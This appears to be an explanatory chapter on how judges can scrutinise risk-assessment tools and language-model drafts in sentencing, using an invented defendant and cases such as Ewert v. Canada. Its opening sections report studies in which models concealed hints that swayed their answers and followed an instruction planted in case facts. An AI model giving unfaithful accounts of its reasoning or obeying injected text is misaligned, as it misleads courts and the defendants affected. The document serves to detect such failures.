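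In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 70% of the time on average. Individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

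DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in the new study and 39% in the old one, but the gap is not good evidence of rapid progress. Young attributes it partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall average from 70% to 83%. Both studies found that a model can follow a hint without mentioning it in its explanation.

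Young found that hints applying social pressure were among those the models acknowledged least often. They acknowledged the hint 54% of the time when the question mentioned a professor's opinion, and 36% when it claimed that the model had given that answer before. A judge who writes "I am minded to dismiss this appeal; please analyse the arguments" gives the model a similar hint. Young also used a rougher count based on keywords, and found an acknowledgment in about 88% of the models' working but only 29% of their final answers. Court software that shows only the conclusion may therefore hide the one place where the hint appears.

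These were mostly general-knowledge and science questions. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested legal reasoning more directly, with seven models and 30 cases per model in each comparison. They kept the facts the same and changed the legal authority, asking, for instance, whether the facts showed a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether they showed a breach of Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of answers. But in the human rights and US Supreme Court tasks, the verdict changed with the authority in only 30% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the pair of authorities.

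Some of the unchanged verdicts will have been right, since the same facts can breach both articles or neither. The paper's lowest figures, 0% to 22%, come from a task in which the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". A careful lawyer might give the same answer there, because the surrounding text still shows what the precedent was about. The study still shows that naming the right article is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, even when the authority is genuine, but it doesn't prove that models ignore the law they cite.

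The same researchers disguised an instruction to find a violation as a registry note and hid it in the facts. Five models then found a violation in 73% to 96% of cases. Half the cases involved real violations, so the models would have reached some of those verdicts anyway, but the rates are still alarming for a system that reads documents written by the parties.

Training can also make a model's stated reasons less reliable. *JPO* (2026), which describes a system for predicting criminal judgments, used a "teacher" model to write sample reasoning for the system to learn from. The teacher had access to the correct outcome, and in early experiments it worked backwards from that outcome to a justification. The developers had to constrain it to reason forwards from the facts. A court buying a system trained on model-written reasoning could ask the developer whether the model that wrote the reasoning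 had access to the correct outcomes.

### Changing a fact that should not matter

A judge can't inspect the calculation inside a language model, but can alter the input and see whether the output changes. If altering a legally irrelevant fact changes the recommendation, something other than the stated reasons was affecting it.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale with Chinese criminal cases. They varied 65 facts that should not affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court had broadcast the trial online. On average, changing one of these facts altered the model's output in between 15% and 18% of cases; the paper gives both figures. Some changes had a consistent effect, such as more lenient sentences for women. Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized and did not write out their reasoning first,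 so a court's current system may do better or worse.

The order of the parties' arguments is even easier to change. Suttle and Lillis gave 20 model set-ups the facts of a case and one argument for each side, then tested them again with the order of the parties reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The larger commercial models changed the winner less often, in 11% to 18% of trials. These were hard appeals on which real judges had split, so the rates would probably be lower in routine cases. The researchers also noticed that a model's choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just given.

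Some of this movement is ordinary variation, because language models can give different answers to identical inputs. When Suttle and Lillis supplied no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8% or 11% of runs, depending on its settings, compared with 11% when they reversed the order of the arguments. For that model, the order may have made little difference. Most of the other models changed their answers much more often after the reversal than without arguments. When Sadhu and colleagues rephrased a question without altering its meaning, 14% to 23% of verdicts also changed. Anyone who runs the test should first repeat the original input several times to see how much the answers vary without any change.

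If a language model had drafted a sentencing recommendation for Mr A, the judge or a court expert could run these versions:

| Change to the input | What should happen |
|---|---|
| None; run it again several times | Same sentence, same main reasons |
| Put the defence submissions before the prosecution's | Same sentence, same main reasons |
| Change Mr A's home town | Same sentence, same main reasons |
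| Change the burglary from an empty shop to an occupied home at night | A more severe sentence, with reasons that mention the change |

The last row is necessary because a system that always recommended custody would pass the first three. *JPO* describes a larger version of this check, in which legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and measured how often the outcome changed as it should.

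A judge testing an AI draft needs to compare its reasons as well as the sentence it recommends. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that rank summaries and not court cases, proposes that both the decision and its explanation should stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes. Suppose the draft cites Mr A's record to justify custody when the prosecution's submissions come first, but cites the harm to the shopkeeper when they come second. The sentence is the same both times, but the reasons look as though the model fitted them to the sentence.

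Choosing an irrelevant fact takes some legal judgment. Hu and colleagues excluded certain offences from some comparisons because, for example, a defendant's occupation matters in a bribery case. Mr A's occupation should make no difference, unless he was a locksmith who had fitted the shop's locks.

A recommendation that stays the same in one test proves little. If a system changes its recommendation in 15% of cases when someone reverses the arguments, a judge who tries it on one case has an 85% chance of seeing no change. Across 20 unrelated cases, that chance falls to about 4%. A court expert should therefore run the full test on old cases before judges start to rely on the system. The judge in Mr A's case can still reverse the submissions on whatever system the court has approved, which takes a few minutes, and a change in the recommendation would be directly relevant to the decision.

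The test also works on a risk tool with secret weights if the company lets the court rerun a score with one fact corrected. Rodríguez could have used such a rerun without the company having to publish its formula.

Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand what result would count as a failure. Otherwise, a judge who dislikes the first output can keep adjusting the input until they get one they prefer, then treat it as independent support. If the recommendation for Mr A changes from custody to a community sentence when the defence goes first, the test does not show which output is right. The judge should set both aside and go back to the submissions.

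## What data lie behind the recommendation, about other people and about this one?

Rerunning a score can show that a system applies its rule consistently, but a consistent rule still gives bad recommendations if the data are bad. Two sets of data lie behind Mr A's label. The tool's developers used records of other people to choose the five facts and to estimate how often people with each total are arrested again. An assessor then entered the facts about Mr A. A wrong date on the form can spoil the result even if the tool is well built, and the result is of little use if the developers' records came from people nothing like Mr A.

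### Whose records, and what the developers counted

To build a risk assessment tool, developers take a sample of people who passed through certain courts or prisons in certain years, record facts about them, and find out which of them, within a set period, had the outcome the tool is meant to predict. Somebody should then validate the tool, which means testing its predictions on people whose records the developers did not use. A test on the original sample makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because some patterns in any sample arise by chance and will not recur.

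Suppose the manual for Mr A's tool (invented, like the rest of his case) describes a sample of 4,000 men who left prison in one region between 2006 and 2008. Mr A lives in a different region, is awaiting sentence rather than leaving prison, and was a small child when the developers collected their data. Each difference is a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the tool on people like him, though none of them shows that it is wrong about him.

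The judge also needs to know whether the developers counted missed court dates, arrests or convictions. A court sees who fails to appear, but an arrest is only a rough sign of an offence. Many offenders are never caught, and some people who are arrested did nothing wrong.

Suppose two districts have 100 young men each, and 30 in each district commit an offence. If police catch 20 of them in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other, then even though the men offended at the same rate, the records show twice the risk in the heavily patrolled district. Any fact more common there, such as an early first conviction, may then add more points to a risk score than it should.

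Collecting more arrest data from the same patrols would not correct this. Using convictions instead would remove some innocent people but miss more of the guilty. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that researchers often give too little attention to how outcomes are recorded in validation studies. A judge can't repair the data but can be more wary of a prediction of "any arrest" than of a prediction of arrest for serious violence, since police have much less choice about whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for possessing cannabis.

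### The people whose outcomes nobody saw

Developers can learn whether someone reoffends in the community only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where "label" means the recorded outcome.

The gap matters because judges don't choose whom to release at random. They respond to things that the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, to use Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples. If judges read these signs at all well, the people they release will be safer than the people they lock up with the same score.

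The invented figures for Mr A's tool show how badly this can mislead. Of 100 people who score 10, police would arrest 70 within two years if all of them stayed in the community. Suppose judges imprison 60 and release the 40 who seem safest, and police arrest 20 of those 40. The recorded arrest rate is then 50%. If judges released everyone who scored 8, the recorded rate for that group is the true one, 55%. Anyone who relied on the records would conclude that people who score 10 are safer than people who score 8. If judges had instead released the people most likely to be arrested, the recorded rate for a score of 10 would be higher than the true 70%.

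Judges who follow a tool can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to check it. If they imprison everyone with 6 points or more, after a few years there will be no recent records of such people living in the community. Tracking them after release is a poor substitute, because they will be older and prison may have changed them.

A judge can roughly gauge the size of the problem by asking how many people with the defendant's score were free during the validation study. Suppose 90 out of 100 were free and police arrested 36 of them, or 40%. Depending on how many of the other 10 would have been arrested if released, the true figure lies between 36 and 46 in 100. If only 10 were free and police arrested 4, the observed rate is still 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 94 in 100.

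### Does the sample resemble the defendant?

Slobogin uses the term "empirical materiality" for the match between the people whose data underlie an expert's opinion and the person in court. *Daubert*, the American decision on scientific evidence, calls a similar requirement "fit". Slobogin borrows a list of features to compare from a 2010 article by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid, and a judge could easily adapt that list to Mr A.

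| Feature to compare | What Mr A's judge might ask |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity, social and economic position | Did the sample include many men in their early twenties? |
| Level and type of past offending | Were they burglars with short records, or mostly people with long or violent ones? |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | Did the developers recruit them from a secure hospital? |
| Treatment or other help received | How many were in drug treatment, as he is? |
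| Outcome predicted | Was it any arrest, or serious violence? |
| Setting | Were they living in the community or in an institution? |
| Country | Has anyone tested the tool here? |

No sample will match the defendant in every respect. Of the 4,000 men in the invented sample, perhaps 300 were burglars under 25, and perhaps 20 of those were in drug treatment, too few to support a reliable percentage. Slobogin accepts that courts must decide how close a match to require, but he would exclude a tool validated on people who differ significantly from the defendant, even if it was accurate for those people. His example is a tool validated on people with serious mental illness and then used on a sex offender.

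Experts who rely on experience also draw on a sample of people. A psychiatrist who has only assessed people in emergency psychiatric settings may know little about a sex offender with a personality disorder. This mismatch is easier to hide when no manual describes the sample.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned judges that nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, but it still let them use the scores. It also upheld the developer's claim that it could keep its methods secret. Slobogin objects that this secrecy hid the characteristics of the people whose data the company had used to develop the tool. The warning was a good one, but Wisconsin judges had no practical way to find out how much it mattered in the case before them.

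Using a tool in a new place can make its percentages wrong even if it still ranks people in the right order. Suppose police in Mr A's city make half as many arrests as police in the region where the developers collected their data. Of 100 people with 6 points, 20 will be arrested instead of 40. People with 10 points will still be arrested more often than people with 6, but if officials set the cut-off for custody at 6 points because that meant a 40% risk, the tool will now recommend custody for people with a 20% risk.

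Keeping a tool for years can have the same effect. Slobogin lists changes in the local population, in crime and arrest rates, in policing, and in the alternatives to prison that a court can offer. If a court starts sending text-message reminders, a tool built on earlier cases will probably overstate the risk of missed hearings. The facts that best predict crime can also change, so questions that were useful fifteen years ago may no longer be the right ones. Slobogin wants periodic audits by people independent of the developer. A local audit can be simple. Researchers score recent cases from the court's area and compare the predicted rates with what happened.

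### *Ewert v. Canada*

The best-known ruling on a mismatch of this kind concerned a prison service rather than a sentencing judge. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the claimant was Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools:

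| Tool | Use |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Assessing psychopathy, and also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Chance of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender | Risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

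The service had considered results from some of these tools when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole. He argued that the developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree, because of cultural differences. He could not say whether the bias was slight and tolerable or "profound and intolerable". Researchers had several ways to check for it, but nobody had completed such a check on these tools. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist did predict reoffending by Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert,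 Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid and unbiased, but the trial judge preferred Hart's evidence.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this was a duty to keep good records and did not extend to test results, and that a risk score can predict well or badly but cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate". The majority of the court rejected both arguments. It thought the service had all the more reason to check the results of these tools because it valued them as scientific.

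The courts disagreed most sharply about what Ewert had to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against him because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to show this. The question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps, and it had known of the concerns since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although it could have. To keep using them, it had at least to find out whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the answer, it might have to change how it used them or stop.

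The court did not find that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had not shown either that the tools were irrelevant to predicting risk or that they led to harsher treatment. The ruling also left every past decision about him in place, and he would have to bring a separate challenge to overturn any of them. The court enforced a duty that a statute placed on the prison service, so the ruling does not itself stop a Canadian judge from considering a score at sentencing.

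Its reasoning about proof is still useful to a judge. A prisoner or defendant can't get the thousands of records needed to show that a tool fails for people like him, but the agency using it often can. If he gives a good reason to doubt the tool and the agency has never checked for the problem, it seems fair to count the missing research against the agency.

### What happened after *Ewert*

Canada's prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator (2024), reported in June 2024 that the service had not publicly responded to the ruling, was still using the tools and still insisted that they were valid enough. Researchers linked to the University of Regina had sent the service a proposal for a new tool designed with Indigenous communities, but the ombudsman found no concrete plans to go ahead.

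However, the service had commissioned a review by outside academics. Olver and colleagues examined 91 studies of 22 tools and found that most tools met at least the minimum standard for predicting outcomes among Indigenous people. But most predicted less well for them than for others, and tools based on facts that cannot change did worst.

Later research gave one of the five tools more support. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study by Lee, Hanson and Blais of men convicted of sexual crimes. The study tested Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, over ten years. An Indigenous man who reoffended had a higher score than an Indigenous man who did not in 66% of comparisons, compared with 72% for White men. The predicted reoffending rates also matched the actual rates. A related tool, Static-2002R, overestimated Indigenous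 men's risk of reoffending, but that finding rested on only 101 men.

This is the kind of research the court had asked for, and it answers part of Ewert's complaint. But Hanson helped create Static-99, so it would be good for an independent team to repeat the work. Officials had already classified all the men in the study as high-risk or high-needs, so the study is less informative about an Indigenous man who hasn't been classified that way.

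The service also tested its own Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level and was not one of the five tools. The sample included 5,967 newly admitted Indigenous men and 2,023 returning after losing conditional release, according to the Government of Canada's summary. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* found that the scale still predicts outcomes, according to its catalogue entry. The ombudsman wants outside experts to do this research instead.

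People can agree that a tool works less well for a group and still disagree about whether to use it. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* concludes that the common scales are weaker for Indigenous offenders but supports using validated ones until there is better research. The ombudsman thinks the evidence shows a need for different tools. The choice depends largely on what would replace the current tools in the meantime. A 2022 audit found that staff were more likely to override the Custody Rating Scale to set a higher security level when the prisoner was Indigenous, so relying on staff judgment alone might make matters worse.

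### The facts entered for this person

The two dissenting judges in *Ewert* read the duty of accuracy more narrowly, as covering factual information about a prisoner such as his age, criminal record and behaviour in prison. They would have dismissed Ewert's case, but even on their reading the service had to get those facts right. A sentencing judge can check such facts without training in statistics.

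One wrong entry among the 4,000 records behind Mr A's tool would hardly affect it, but a wrong entry in his own file could send him to prison. One of his two earlier convictions might belong to a cousin with the same name, or the two might really be one conviction, which the police and the court recorded under different dates. Correcting either mistake would remove the 2 points he got for having two or more earlier convictions and lower his score to 4, below the cut-off. If either of the other two facts that count against him were wrong, correcting it would also bring him below the cut-off.

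Missing information can be just as important. If the assessor cannot confirm that Mr A is in treatment and leaves the drug question blank, the software might add nothing, add 2 points or produce no score. A rule that adds points for blanks would penalise a defendant who stays silent on his lawyer's advice. The judge should ask whether the form has any blanks and how the system handles them.

Some questions have no plain factual answer. One probation officer might count weekend cannabis as "untreated drug use", while another might count only drug use that seems connected to the person's crimes. Slobogin warns that even when assessors use a tool with fixed weights, they can disagree considerably about items that are open to interpretation, such as a diagnosis or "violent crime". Two people with the same history may then get different scores because different officers interviewed them.

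Assessors sometimes adjust the result. An officer who thinks Mr A's record is worrying might move him from "high" to "very high", even though his record has already added 4 points. Slobogin cites research in which such adjustments often made predictions less accurate, partly because they counted the same facts twice. He would allow an adjustment only if valid research supports it. The judge should at least see the original result.

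### The answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner mentioned earlier, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board refused to release him. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes the refusal to his high COMPAS score. According to *Code of Silence*, the prison employee who completed his assessment had wrongly answered "yes" to a question.

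Rodríguez didn't have the tool's weights, so he had to find other evidence that the mistake mattered. After many years in prison, he knew men with similar backgrounds who were willing to show him their results. One man's form matched his except for question 19, and the comparison persuaded Rodríguez that this answer was "changing everything".

Comparing a few forms was clever, but it cannot settle whether a disputed answer matters. Men who gave the same answers might have differed in age, which also affects a COMPAS score. Most defendants would have no forms to compare, so they should not be the ones who have to find this out.

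A corrected score might not have freed him either, since the board could refuse people with low scores. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* reviewed 168 transcripts of New York parole refusals and found that in 85% of them the person had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only refusals, so it can't show how much a high score harms someone's chances.

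### What went into the language model

A language model's data about other people are the enormous body of text it learned from, and nobody can give the judge a useful description of who is in it. Its data about this person are whatever the court typed or uploaded. Some systems also search the web or draw on earlier conversations, so the judge should ask whether this one does.

Suppose a clerk uploads the police summary, Mr A's criminal record and both sides' submissions, but overlooks the letter from his drug clinic. The model might write that there is "no evidence" he has dealt with his drug use. A judge who checks the draft against the uploaded documents will not notice the error, because the letter is not among them. Comparing the list of uploads with the court's own index of the file would catch the omission.

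Facts that the draft adds need a different check. The draft might refer to Mr A's "long-standing addiction" when the file mentions only some recent drug use. The model may have produced the phrase because addiction and burglary often appear together in the text it learned from. The judge or clerk should trace each statement of fact to a page in the file and strike out any that can't be traced.

### Documents to ask for

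A court that uses a tool should already have most of the documents below, and an assessor or clerk should be able to produce the rest quickly. If nobody has done a local validation study, the judge should not assume that the tool's percentages hold locally.

- The developer's description of the sample: who was in it, where and when, and what counted as the outcome.
- The latest local validation study, with its date, its authors, and the number of people with the defendant's score who were free to reoffend.
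- The scoring instructions, including the definition of each item and the rule for blanks.
- The completed score sheet, with the assessor's name and a source and date for every answer.
- The original result and the written reasons for any adjustment.
- The criminal record and other documents from which the assessor took the answers, with any corrections the defendant has asked for.
- For a language model, the full instruction, a list of everything supplied with it, and the unedited output.

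## Which facts about the person are fixed, which can change, and how does the system treat them?

Even if every answer on Mr A's score sheet is correct, the judge should find out which of those facts he could have changed.

A static factor is a fact used in prediction that the person cannot change, such as age at first conviction. A dynamic factor is one that can change, such as employment or drug use. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, a study of the questionnaires and score sheets behind several American tools, Karp (2023) points out that a treatment programme can work on dynamic factors but not on static ones.

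Some facts are hard to classify as static or dynamic. Mr A's age changes every year, but he has no control over it, so it counts as static. Time since the last offence also increases by itself, but only while the person doesn't reoffend, so a judge can reasonably treat it as dynamic. The Public Safety Assessment has one factor for hearings missed in the past two years and another for older ones, so a missed hearing moves from the first factor to the second after two years but is never dropped.

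Whether an illness or addiction is treated as fixed depends on how the item is worded. "Has had a diagnosis of schizophrenia" remains true of someone who has been well for ten years, but "has symptoms now" does not. Arizona's Offender Screening Tool has an item for a "history of problems with drug use", which treatment cannot remove. Mr A's tool scores untreated drug use, so he lost those points when he entered treatment. The LSI-R, the tool in the *Malenchik* case, has an item for current mental health treatment, so someone could gain a point by starting to see a psychiatrist.

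Changing a fact about a person may not lower their risk of reoffending. A marker helps predict reoffending, but changing it does not affect the risk. When a changeable risk factor improves, the person becomes less likely to reoffend, though the improvement may not be the reason. A factor is a cause only if intervening to improve it lowers the risk.

If people with jobs reoffend less, unemployment is at least a marker of reoffending. If people who find jobs then become less likely to reoffend, it is a changeable risk factor, but it may still not be a cause, because some of them may have looked for work after deciding to stop offending. To show that it is a cause, researchers could give jobs to people chosen at random and compare them with people who got no such help. A marker is enough for a forecast, but a judge who tries to prevent crime by making a job a condition of a community sentence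 is assuming that unemployment is a cause.

### What four tools count

| Tool | Static factors | Dynamic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | All nine: age, charges, record and missed hearings | None |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Almost all of the twelve, including diagnosis, family history and age at first offence | Few, if any |
| LSI-R | Criminal history | Work, companions, attitudes and others, all added into the same total |
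| COMPAS | Most of what goes into the risk scores, as far as outsiders can tell | Some inputs to the risk scores, and most of the nineteen separate "need" scales |

*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists the factors the Public Safety Assessment uses. A California Courts leaflet lists what the tool ignores, including employment, education and past drug use, so a defendant who finds work the day after his arrest gets the same scores as before. Slobogin quotes the developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, who defend a similar choice on the grounds that a comprehensive set of static factors currently gives the best long-term prediction of violence before release.

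The LSI-R includes dynamic factors because it is also meant to guide treatment. Its developers, the criminologist Donald Andrews and the psychologist James Bonta, also devised the risk-need-responsivity model, which correctional services use to decide whom to treat, for what and how. According to Public Safety Canada's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007), the model dates from the 1980s and was formalized in 1990. Under its risk principle, treatment should go to people with a higher risk of reoffending. Under its need principle, treatment should address "criminogenic needs", meaning changeable problems linked to crime, such as drug use. Under its responsivity principle, treatment should be delivered in a way that suits the individual, since a written course, for example, won't help someone who can't read.

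Andrews and Bonta list eight main areas to assess: criminal history, attitudes, companions, personality, substance abuse, family, education and work, and leisure. Seven of these can change at least in part, so the list is useful to a probation officer planning a year of supervision. That does not mean all eight belong in a score a judge uses to choose between prison and release.

COMPAS keeps its need scales separate from its risk scores, and the company says that the need scales are "not meant to be predictive". But Karp reproduces a report headed "Risk Assessment" that prints both on one page and marks needs as "Probable" or "Highly Probable". She also quotes *State v. Samsa*, a Wisconsin case, as saying that high needs can be used to "determine and attempt to predict criminal behavior". Anyone reading that page without the manual could also mistake the need scales for predictions.

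### What Mr A could have done about his score

Mr A's dynamic points fell from 4 to 0 between arrest and sentencing. His 6 static points alone still meet the cut-off, so nothing he does before he turns 25 can change the recommendation. With this tool, whether a person's efforts can change the recommendation depends entirely on how many of the three static facts apply to them.

| Static facts that apply | Lowest total | Highest total | When the tool recommends custody |
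|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | Never |
| One | 2 | 6 | If he is out of work and has untreated drug use |
| Two | 4 | 8 | If he is out of work or has untreated drug use |
| Three | 6 | 10 | Always |

When Mr A turns 25, he will move from the bottom row to the one above. He can then stay below the cut-off by keeping his job and staying in treatment, but losing either would bring him back to 6.

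A tool can therefore include dynamic factors that make no difference to its recommendation for the people most likely to go to prison. The judge can check this by asking for the lowest total score the person could reach by his own efforts. If that score is at or above the cut-off, the judge should not tell him that the recommendation reflects his failure to change.

The label also doesn't show that Mr A's score fell from 10 points to 6, because both scores count as "high risk". In the invented figures used earlier, the arrest rate is 70% for people with 10 points and 40% for people with 6.

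### Counting the record twice

A court usually considers a defendant's record before it looks at any score. Suppose guidelines in Mr A's court set 6 to 12 months for a first burglary and 12 to 24 months for a burglar with two earlier convictions. His record has already doubled the range. If the judge then chooses the top of that range because of the "high risk" label, the record counts again, since it supplies 4 of his 6 points. The tool itself counts his conviction at 17 twice, once as his first conviction and again as one of his two earlier convictions.

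Indiana's Court of Appeals objected to something similar in *Rhodes v. State* (2008), two years before *Malenchik*. The trial judge had weighed the evidence independently and then counted an LSI-R score as a further reason for a longer sentence. According to the passage Karp quotes, the appeal judges thought the tool seemed to repeat facts the trial judge had already considered, including criminal history, education and employment.

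Using one fact for two purposes isn't always wrong. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) worry less about a criminal record than about most other factors, because repeated crime can make someone both more to blame and more likely to offend again. Lawmakers who base punishment on both blame and risk may want the record to count toward both.

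Mr A's score consists of 4 points for his convictions and 2 for being under 25, and the judge already knew both facts. The score may help the judge by showing how strongly these facts together predict arrest, but it is a mistake to treat it as new evidence that confirms his record.

### Why youth cuts both ways

American law often treats young people as less to blame for their crimes. The US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). Some states have more lenient rules for offenders under 21 or 25. But the impulsiveness that reduces a young man's blame also makes him more likely to offend, and a judge concerned with preventing crime could see that as a reason to keep him in prison.

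Stevenson and Slobogin measured how heavily COMPAS relies on age. They had scores for 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the company's formula, so they tested how much of the variation each known fact could explain. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the score for violence. Current charge and criminal record together explained only about 20%. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Some of age's apparent effect may come from things that go with youth, such as unemployment, which were missing from the data. For the general reoffending score, age explained 27%.

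Tools with published weights show the same pattern. On Virginia's 2017 worksheets for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old got 21 more points than an otherwise identical 50-year-old. Having three or more prior adult felony convictions added 15 points.

Stevenson and Slobogin accept that youth might properly raise the estimate of a defendant's risk while lowering the estimate of his blame. Youth should never raise blame, but the label "high risk" can lead a judge to make that mistake because it sounds like a comment on character. They compare two imagined defendants. James is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has served two years in prison and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. COMPAS could well give both men the same score for violence, and a judge who sees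 only the scores may think as badly of James as of Carl.

The Florida Supreme Court corrected a similar error in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial judge had accepted that Huckaby's serious mental illness made him less blameworthy, but sentenced him to death partly because of the heinous way he committed the crime. The higher court reversed the sentence because, so far as the record showed, the illness had also caused him to commit it that way.

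Some dynamic factors can also raise a person's risk score while giving a judge a reason for leniency. Mr A was unemployed and using drugs when police arrested him, which added 4 points to his score. A judge might have treated his hardship and addiction as mitigating.

Stevenson and Slobogin want each report to name the three facts that contributed most to the person's score, so that the judge can weigh youth as a reason for less blame as well as a sign of higher risk. They do not ask for age to be removed from the tool, which would probably make it less accurate. Judges seem to need the help. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% said they were "very familiar" with the state's sentencing tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

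Mr A's judge should also consider that if Mr A goes to prison for 18 months, he will turn 25 there and lose the "high risk" label. When a judge lengthens a sentence because someone is young, that person can easily still be serving it after the reason no longer applies.

### Attitudes, friends and family

Karp's evidence suggests that counting more of what people can change, the obvious remedy if fixed facts seem unfair, can make a tool worse. She cites a 2013 study in which Michael Caudy and colleagues examined 24,972 people assessed with the LSI-R. One way to judge a factor is to pair people who reoffended with people who didn't and see how often the person who reoffended had the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

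| Part of the LSI-R | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 58% | 50% |
| Companions | 56% | 56% |
| Family and marriage | 54% | 52% |
| Criminal history | 65% | 60% |
| Whole score | 63% | 59% |

In both samples, the whole score did slightly worse than criminal history alone. A 2003 study in Pennsylvania found that only 8 of the tool's 54 items were associated with reoffending and dropping the rest made it more accurate. Among about 25,000 California parolees, four static facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted slightly better than COMPAS.

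These findings count more heavily against some dynamic factors than others. The 8 items retained in Pennsylvania included drug problems and unstable housing. When researchers tested 63 items for a new pretrial tool in 2008, they kept only six, but these covered drug use and employment as well as criminal history. Mr A's tool includes questions about work and drugs, so it looks better on this evidence than a tool with questions about opinions.

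Opinions are also hard to score. Idaho's guide to the LSI-R gives a score of 2 to someone "supportive of a relatively pro-social lifestyle" and 3 to someone "committed and invested in society's institutions". The Pennsylvania study found that assessors agreed on this item 72% of the time, but the state's parole board wanted at least 80%.

Some items penalise views that many law-abiding people share. The questionnaire for Arizona's tool asked whether it is "okay to have tattoos or bodypiercing". In the shorter version of the tool, agreeing could add one point, the same as an earlier felony conviction. COMPAS has asked people whether they agree that "The law doesn't help average people". In a 2021 poll, 68% of Americans thought the criminal justice system needed major changes or a complete overhaul.

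Karp argues that American judges may not lawfully use such answers at sentencing. She relies on *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992). Prosecutors in that case told the jury that Dawson, a murderer, belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, which they described only as a white racist prison gang. Dawson and his victim were both white, and the jury heard nothing about violence by the gang. The US Supreme Court overturned his death sentence because the evidence proved only his abstract beliefs, which the First Amendment protects. Karp concludes that a belief must have some connection with the crime before a judge may use it at sentencing, and that a statistical link between the belief and reoffending is not enough.

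*Dawson* may not go that far. The court also said that a person's associations can often help show future danger. In 1997, a federal appeals court allowed evidence of membership in the same gang when prosecutors had shown that the gang committed violent acts. But an opinion about tattoos seems unlikely to pass either version of the test.

Family ties raise a different objection, because the person is scored for a crime someone else committed. The LSI-R adds to the score of someone with a "criminal family/spouse". If Mr A's father had a conviction, Mr A could not change that any more than he could change his own record. Karp argues that counting a relative's record violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She thinks the law probably protects friendships less, although her statistical objections still apply to counting them.

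### Using changeable facts to plan treatment

Dynamic factors are more useful for deciding what a sentence should contain than how long it should last. Andrews and Bonta argue in *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice Policy and Practice* that decades of harsher punishment have failed to reduce reoffending, and that programmes following their model are a better option. A probation officer can't use static factors, such as Mr A's age at his first conviction (17), to decide what to do next in such a programme.

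Karp replies that treating a factor is unlikely to achieve much if the factor barely predicts reoffending. She notes that correlations are low even in the 1996 review of 131 studies that developers often cite. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, substance abuse averaged 0.14, and even an adult criminal record averaged only 0.18.

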